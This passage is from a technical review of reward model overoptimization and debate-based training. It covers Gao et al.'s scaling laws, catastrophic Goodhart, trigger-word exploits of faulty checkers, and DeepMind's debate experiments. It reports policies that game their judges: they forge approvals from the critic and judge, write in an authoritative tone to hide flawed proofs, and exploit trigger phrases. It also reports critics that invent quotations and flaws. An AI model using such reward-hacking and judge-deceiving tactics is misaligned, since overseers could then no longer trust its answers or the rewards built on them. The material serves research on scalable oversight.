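Under the tilt formula, average reward keeps rising as the penalty β weakens, but average quality rises only at first. The reward ranks A above B, and the policy initially writes C rarely, so training improves quality by removing B. Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at about β = 0.035. With a weaker penalty, the policy shifts to C, because C's reward is slightly higher than A's. Average quality falls to 0.55 at β = 0.005 and 0.40 at β = 0.002, where nearly every output is C.

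### The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Researchers had often seen true performance fall in this way, but measuring the decline required too many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) replaced those judgements with labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policy never received during training.

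The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results. Each has two fitted constants, α for the initial gain and γ for the later loss. (Gao and colleagues write β for γ, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) The location and height of each peak follow from the formulas:

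| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − γd) | d(α − γ ln d) |
| Peak at d = | α/(2γ) | e^(α/γ − 1) |
| Height of peak | α²/(4γ) | γe^(α/γ − 1) |
| Gain entirely lost at | 4 times the peak's KL divergence | about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

The constants differ between the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise or fall, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

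One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are therefore much less regular than the average curve.

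Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines in the gold score. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, and most of the benefit came from a smaller γ. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference.

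A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that policies able to manipulate the reward model deliberately might not follow the same pattern.

A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

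They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error, modeled as independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score, can't produce this decline. Choosing answers with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, but by less than the proxy predicts.

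In debate, the gold model corresponds to the judge. The experiments therefore measure the errors that the reward model adds when it copies a judge whose verdicts count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up omits mistakes in the labels. A systematic error by the judge would affect the gold score too, so true accuracy could fall while the gold score and the reward model's score were both still rising.

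### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results with half the typical error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

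Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Allowing more KL divergence (K) helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. After that, the policy is choosing between answers that the data can't distinguish. Developers should therefore let K grow with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

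To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n achieved. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained only 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results support strongly diminishing returns more firmly than they support the exact formula. The shape changed little when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

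These experiments used the gold model as the standard of truth, and the added errors were random. Log M therefore measures how much a developer can learn about a judge's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score in proportion to log k. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small open models. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

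Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting from the original, the policy failed to recover, even with a newer reward model. Its answers had become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of answers to learn from. New labels also correct only the reward model's departures from the judge, not the judge's own systematic errors.

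### Extreme scores and catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a policy stays very close to the starting policy and earns an enormous reward, but is no better.

This can happen if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but don't become rare as quickly as an exponential curve would require. Suppose a policy raises the probability of scores above some high threshold t to 1/t. Each of these answers earns more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about 1. The KL divergence needed is roughly

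(1/t) × ln(1/(t × P)),

where P is the starting probability of a score above t. If P is 1/t³, a heavy tail, the cost is about 0.09 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. If P is e^(−t), a light tail, it is 0.95 at t = 100 and approaches 1. With a heavy tail, the policy can therefore get the same increase in reward for almost no KL divergence by using fewer but more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for an increase of any size.

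Nearly all of the policy's answers stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. A stronger KL penalty wouldn't rule out such policies, since their divergence can be arbitrarily small. The theorem shows that they exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty will more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence matters as much as light tails. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting strongly for high scores is no better than choosing at random.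 They suspect that such dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

Real reward models seem to be mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and searched for token sequences that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (natural-log units), but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so rarer texts could still score higher.

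Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave a reward model's scores heavy tails by raising them to powers of up to 10, which kept the answers in the same order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and measured quality with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, measured quality rose and then collapsed. Measured quality was much more stable when they replaced KL with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in any answer's probability more heavily than KL does.

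A verdict used directly as a reward can't have this problem, because it lies between 0 and 1. A reward model's score has no such limit unless developers convert it to a probability. But ordinary exploitation is still possible with bounded rewards. Judge S never gives a reward above 1, yet its errors are common enough at the start of training that the policy can adopt them with little KL divergence.

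### Delay, plateau or collapse

Gao's experiments show how a reward model can fail, but they don't isolate the effect of a particular systematic error. Egashira and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two models for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often each model solved 500 new problems on a single attempt:

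| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers containing a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
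| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three harmful outcomes. In a delay, the policy reaches about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. In a plateau, it stops improving too early. In a collapse, it loses ability it had before. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, as Rad and colleagues' noise equation predicts for random errors. OLMo's 13.5-point loss with random false negatives is a large exception, at least within 500 steps. Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses.

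The plateaus happened much as they would with judge S. When the checker accepted nearly correct numbers, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. The checker then accepted nearly every answer, which left few differences in reward to learn from. The policies didn't collapse, since getting close to the right number is also a step towards getting it right.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and continued with mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code for the calculation and then made up its output. In one example, the code was a correct plan for a sum whose answer is 79.637, but the model reported −33.054. Training had rewarded a way of answering that interfered with the arithmetic.

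The two errors also caused different kinds of damage. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of the problems, almost as many as the 91.0% with a perfect checker. It could still produce the right answer, but not reliably. The model trained with the "python" error solved only 4.0% in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All these experiments used arithmetic and artificial errors, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how often it occurs with real judges.

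### Conditional advantage

To explain why trigger words differ, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern. They compute each answer's advantage with a perfect checker and then average it over the answers that contain the pattern:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of answers containing the pattern.

Suppose a group has two right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one of the wrong answers, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in both wrong answers and one of the right answers, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

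The researchers then trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase had appeared in 5–15% of answers. These are four of the results:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
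| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. They were part of normal solutions, so rewarding them preserved most of the arithmetic. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm. Correct answers seldom contained them, so they disappeared as training made correct answers more common, before the policy could exploit them.

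The tilt formula can't explain these differences. The checker gives a reward of 1 both to right answers and to answers with the phrase, so under the formula their ratio would stay fixed whatever the phrase was. But models learn habits that apply across questions, such as writing code or repeating the prompt, and the most common rewarded habit can displace the others. This displacement is a stronger version of learning style before correctness.

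To measure conditional advantage, a developer needs known answers and has to know which pattern to test. The measurement can help predict the effect of a weakness the developer already suspects in a judge, but it won't reveal others.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

A checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted numbers close to the right one to accept only those on one side, either above or below. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training with it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. Apparently the policies learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

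The result also depends on the policy. The "python" error had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word during training. But with the "Certainly" error, it plateaued at a lower level than the base models did. Accepting nearly correct numbers made it collapse at most of the tolerances tested, probably because it could already get close to the right number and gained little from being rewarded for that.

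Triggers that worked only some of the time were much less dangerous. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers 80% of the time, the Qwen model's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. This fits the tilt formula, since at 50% the trick earned an average of 0.5, compared with 1 for a right answer.

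Judges with natural weaknesses show a similar range of results. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that was easily swayed by phrases announcing a line of reasoning. When a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment they cover, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But when flawed unit tests accepted some wrong programs, false positives didn't increase over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems didn't suffer. In another study that added eight biases to judges, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

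### How often a true checker must step in

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but it only slightly slowed the collapse with the "python" error. Preventing that collapse required using the perfect checker every second step.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker accepted every answer and its updates no longer changed the policy. Learning then came almost entirely from the perfect checker. When a harmful habit is easy to learn, however, nine faulty updates can do more damage than one correct update can repair.

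In debate, questions with known answers would serve as the perfect checker, and developers could mix them into training. However, Egashira and colleagues used the same type of problem for training steps with and without the perfect checker. If a debate policy can recognise the questions with known answers, it might learn to be accurate on those and persuasive on the rest.

### Why false negatives do less harm

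A systematic false negative shifts the policy towards the right answers that the judge accepts. Suppose judge T accepts only right answers that are authoritative. With the same 200 starting answers, its accuracy is 70% and its J is 0.4, both worse than judge S's. Yet the tilt formula gives a policy that is over 99.9% right at β = 0.1, because only authoritative right answers get any reward. Judge T's J rises to almost 1 as the policy stops writing the right answers that the judge rejects.

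Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected almost all the models' right answers, but this only delayed their improvement. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language-detection software. A developer would want neither behavior, but both models improved at arithmetic.

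False negatives may still reduce a policy's final accuracy when training time is limited, even if the policy can avoid them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised a policy's score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

False negatives can also increase a false positive's advantage over right answers. In the example where a trick appeared in one answer in 1,000, the trick took over because the judge rejected 20% of right answers. If the judge had accepted them all, the trick would have earned no more reward than a right answer and stayed at about 0.2% of answers, even at β = 0.02. When Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejected English with the "Certainly" error, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, which avoided the trigger word, but OLMo collapsed completely.

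## What happened when models were trained on debate verdicts

Experiments with artificial errors can show what a biased reward does to a policy, but not how biased a real debate judge is or whether a critic stops the policy from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The most direct evidence on both comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with each of three sources of reward: a weaker judge reading the solution alone, the same judge reading the solution and a critique, and an answer key.

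The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was less accurate than the policy it was grading.

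| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's ability to tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Declined steadily |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Held up | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the answer key, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45. The gain at the peak is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after it. They found each peak by checking answers against the key. A developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop, and with the lone judge, stopping late produced a worse policy.

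The results come from three runs with the lone judge, four with the critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that the figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is closely related to J:

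MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

where p is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the judge accepts. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61 when half the answers are right and 0.49 when 90% are. A falling MCC could therefore just mean that the policy has improved. That can't explain the decline here, because between 50% and 75% accuracy this judge's MCC would stay between 0.60 and 0.62. The judge's weights never changed either, so the decline shows the policy moving towards answers that the judge assesses badly.

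Slower training may also explain some of debate's stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate training, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, since debate also reached a higher peak. When the researchers matched each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other, neither improved consistently after about 40% of training, which suggests that training had settled. A lone-judge run at the same reduced pace would show how much of the difference remains.

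### What the policy did to the lone judge

The policy learned to add commentary to its solutions, impersonating the judge or a critic and approving of its own work. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but during training its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

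One problem in the published transcripts concerns nine letters that a boss places on a pile in order, one at a time. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy correctly counted 2⁷ = 128 subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might remain untyped, but its solution treated letter 9 as always arriving next and being typed first. Letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the others had been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over the subsets gives 704. After its argument, the policy wrote made-up approvals from the critic and the judge and the remark "Easy win." The judge repeated the argument and accepted 128.

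In a transcript from debate training, the policy had to minimise an expression, and the solution required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The policy used a condition that guarantees only that the cubic's derivative has real roots. The critic objected in fewer than 100 words that the cubic has just one real root at the claimed minimum, so the expression can't reach that value. The judge ruled against the solution. Policies trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but they didn't develop the other tricks used by the policy trained with a judge alone.

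Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The gap between rewards on training and test problems widened a lot when the answer key supplied the rewards, but only a little when the lone judge did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, so the same tricks work on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. This is evidence that a policy can learn a persuasive style faster than it learns to be right.

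### What averaging eight votes can remove

Averaging the judge's eight votes removes much of the random variation in a reward but, like majority voting, can't correct a consistent error. If the judge accepts a wrong answer on 60% of readings, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.49 with one vote to 0.17 with eight, but the expected reward stays at 0.6.

Averaging several of the judge's votes makes the rewards less noisy, so the judge's consistent preferences become easier to learn. This applies to a bias toward authoritative answers as much as to a preference for correct mathematics. Suppose the judge accepts a plain wrong answer on 20% of readings and an authoritative wrong answer on 60%. With one vote each, the authoritative answer gets the higher reward 48% of the time, and most of the other cases are ties. With eight votes each, it gets the higher reward 93% of the time.

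All eight votes also rely on the same critique, so if it contains a convincing but invented error, every vote starts from the same false claim. Sampling more critiques of the same solution would average out false claims that the critic makes occasionally, but not one it has learned to make every time.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

To test a judge that has to rely on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge now deteriorated fastest when it worked without a critic. Adding a critic helped keep the judge's verdicts accurate and made the policy's solutions more accurate, and letting the policy reply to the critic improved both further. With the reply, the weakened judge trained a policy almost as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with a critic. The reply had brought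 no benefit in preliminary runs with the standard judge, where the critic alone already kept the verdicts stable.

The weakened judge with a rebuttal started at a lower MCC than the standard judge with a critic, but its MCC declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting MCC. This fits with random errors mostly slowing learning, while systematic errors are ones the policy can learn to exploit. But the inference rests on a few training curves, and a very low starting MCC would still make training slow.

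The arguments did not become more honest. Against the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the policy used capital letters and accused the critic in turn. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it could read both sides, and the policy's opening solutions improved.

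The researchers also told the policy to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this, and the policy reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without the instruction. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge as well, the critic kept inventing flaws and the verdicts got worse, yet the policy's accuracy still improved by a similar amount. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one following a prompt.

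### Why comparing two answers made things worse

In a preliminary experiment with no critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it did the judge that graded one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences between solutions depended on things other than correctness.

One reason may be that the two solutions in a comparison are often both right or both wrong, so the judge has to choose between them on grounds other than correctness. If 70% of solutions are right, this happens in 58% of pairs (both right in 49%, both wrong in 9%), and every choice still becomes a reward. A judge grading single solutions can give two wrong ones the same low score. This is a warning for developers who collect debate verdicts as comparisons, the usual form of data for reward models, although the experiment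 tested live comparisons and not a reward model fitted to them.

Asking the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps also failed. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format left the policy with less capacity for the mathematics.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic gains from every rejection, deserved or not. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the policy's accuracy remained stable.

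The critic's instructions made little difference by the end of training. One version told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, and another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, they rarely did under either version, and they had learned to object to ambiguous wording in the problems as well as to point out real gaps.

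A word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect a debate-trained critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, and they regard the limit as a temporary solution.

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a policy and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge, had less reassuring results. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. These results came from a single training seed. Considering both studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls debate a promising way to train models but treats exploitation of the judge as an unsolved problem.

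Accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse because training compares answers to the same problem. Suppose a critic's bluster makes the judge accept 50% of right answers instead of 90%, and 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%. J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but right answers still receive more reward than wrong ones, so the policy continues to improve. When the critic wins nearly every time, the rewards become almost equal and the policy has little to learn from. The policy's own tricks do more damage than moderate bluster because they raise the reward of particular wrong answers.

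Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on problems from the MATH dataset. The model could already solve most of them, and the solutions were easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind study used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the trained model's weights.

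Problem difficulty could matter because a critic needs real flaws to find. If 90% of solutions are right, an honest critic wins only 10% of debates, and training will favour any tactic that wins more of the others. But difficulty can't fully explain the difference, because DeepMind's critics also exploited the judge on the harder problems until the researchers imposed a word limit. That limit probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

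The judge may also limit what an honest critic can achieve. In another experiment, the DeepMind team kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

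### Earlier work on training debaters

Before these studies, researchers had mainly asked whether training debaters makes judges more accurate. A 2023 attempt found no significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to find one. Two copies of Llama3-8B read a short story and argued for opposite answers to questions about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

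The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's past verdicts, which made it a kind of reward model, but one that read the debate. The researchers sampled two alternative speeches at each turn, played out the rest of the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side. They then trained the debaters to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence, using a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from stored comparisons without generating new text during the update. They did this twice, each time adding 7,512 comparisons from 1,252 questions.

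On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. The researchers also trained a lone advocate, which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training increased how often it convinced the judge from 36% to 50% of the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the advocate quoted 70% less and mostly repeated itself. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For advocates, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. The only policy in the DeepMind study was much more specialized to its judge.

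Rebuttal doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, produced equally accurate verdicts. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two independent advocates side by side, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. They suggest that an opponent mainly helps training by making tactics such as unsupported claims less rewarding, since these look weaker beside well-supported ones.

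These results are about the quality of verdicts, not the quality of a policy's answers. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so half of the debaters had to defend a wrong answer and none learned which answer to give. More accurate verdicts should make better rewards, but a 4-point gain in average accuracy does not show whether a policy could exploit the remaining errors. The DeepMind study is better evidence on that question because its policy chose its own answers.

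### A live critic and stored verdicts

DeepMind's result applies only partly to a separate policy trained on stored verdicts. One difference is that DeepMind's policy also learned to criticise. Practice at finding errors may have made it better at solving problems, or the two roles may have interfered with each other, which Kenton and colleagues mention as a possible drawback. Neither effect would occur in a policy that never acts as critic.

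The critic's ability to adapt probably matters more. In the DeepMind study, the critic reviewed each new solution and kept learning from the policy's current solutions. If the policy began to rely on an invented theorem, the critic could object in the same batch and earn a reward for it. A fixed reward model may instead treat that theorem as a sign of a competent answer if no critic attacked it in the stored debates.

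The few experiments on critics that don't learn have produced conflicting results. In preliminary DeepMind runs, a frozen critic, which still read every new solution, gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the policy is essential. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n as a stand-in for training and found no such need. On 28 programming, grid-puzzle and formal-proof questions, the chosen solutions were about as accurate with an ordinary prompted critic as when the critic's most effective critiques were selected.

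The amount of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Arcadia chose among a few solutions from an unchanged model, so the critic never faced a policy that had spent thousands of updates learning to get past it. Best-of-n also can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. Arcadia suggests that training the critic may help only once a policy starts to exploit an untrained one. If so, an untrained critic would be good enough for mild selection but inadequate for long training, and a reward model that reads no new critiques would probably fail sooner than that critic.

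One advantage of stored verdicts is that the critic no longer learns, so it can't become better at exploiting the judge, and the runaway critiques in both mathematics studies could not develop during policy training. But any bluffs that already worked on the judge would still be in the labels, and the policy could still learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

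No published experiment appears to have used debate verdicts on right and wrong answers to train a fixed reward model and then used that model to train a separate policy, though several come close. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question, a weak model reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model is like a reward model, but the method doesn't train a policy against it. Elasky and colleagues stopped at the labels and also didn't train a policy.

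*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) includes every stage from debate to trained policy but uses a different kind of verdict. A language model played several characters, such as people aged 20, 40 and 60, who discussed a topic for five rounds. It then acted as referee and scored each statement from 0 to 10 for social bias. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer statements with low scores, then trained a policy against it with a KL penalty. On BBQ, a test of social bias in answering questions, Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 63.4%, but supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 62.9%. Across four models, the full method beat supervised fine-tuning by only 0.5 to 2.1 points.

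The referee in that study rated prejudice in what the characters said, rather than deciding which of two opponents was right. The final accuracy also can't show how many of the referee's mistakes the reward model learned, or whether the policy exploited them. Tracing those errors would require a task with known answers and separate measurements of the judge, the reward model and the policy throughout training.

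## How accurate the judge has to be

A judge that is right 55% of the time and errs at random can train a better policy than one that is right 99% of the time but always errs in favour of the same kind of wrong answer.

If the judge's errors are purely random, any J above zero is enough in principle. The practical minimum depends on the budget, because the number of labels needed grows as 1/J² and training slows as J falls. J also has to be positive on the questions that matter, not just on average. A judge with J = 0.6 on nine-tenths of the questions and J = −0.2 on the rest has an average J of 0.52, but training would make the policy worse on that last tenth.

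If a judge's errors are systematic, no level of average accuracy is enough to make it safe to train on. A developer needs to know how wrong the reward can be on the answers that training makes more common.

### When the reward is nearly right on every answer

Suppose the reward for every possible answer is within ε of its true reward. A policy's average reward, R, is then within ε of its average true reward, T. Training chooses the policy with the highest R, which may not be the policy with the highest T (the "best" one below), but the loss is limited:

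T(chosen) ≥ R(chosen) − ε ≥ R(best) − ε ≥ T(best) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the chosen policy has the highest R, and the other two hold because R and T never differ by more than ε. The chosen policy therefore loses at most 2ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, an answer worth 0.70 might score 0.65 while an answer worth 0.61 scores 0.66. Training then selects the worse answer, which is worth only 0.09 less.

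If answers are either right (1) or wrong (0), any ε below 0.5 is harmless in the end, because every right answer still scores above every wrong one. A judge who accepts each right answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong answer with probability 0.3 meets this condition, because the average verdict on any answer is at most 0.3 from the truth.

This bound holds however far training moves the policy, but it is almost impossible to establish for a real judge because ε is the error on the worst answer the policy could write, including answers nobody has seen. If a certain phrase always gets a wrong answer accepted, ε is 1 and the bound allows the largest possible loss, even if the phrase appears in only one answer in a million.

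### When the reward is nearly right on average

Developers can more easily measure the average error on a sample of the starting policy's answers. Call this average ε. Training then changes how often each answer appears. If no answer becomes more than C times as probable as before, the average error on the new policy's answers is

sum of (new probability × error) ≤ C × sum of (old probability × error) = Cε.

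By the same argument, a policy chosen for its reward loses at most 2Cε compared with any other policy within the same ratio.

The error can grow by the full factor C, as it does with judge S, which accepts every authoritative answer. The judge's verdict is wrong on 20% of the starting answers, and training makes each answer it accepts 1.43 times as likely, so the policy ends up wrong 29% of the time.

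For best-of-n, C is at most n. The method can return a particular answer only if at least one of the n samples is that answer, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's starting probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers have the same score:

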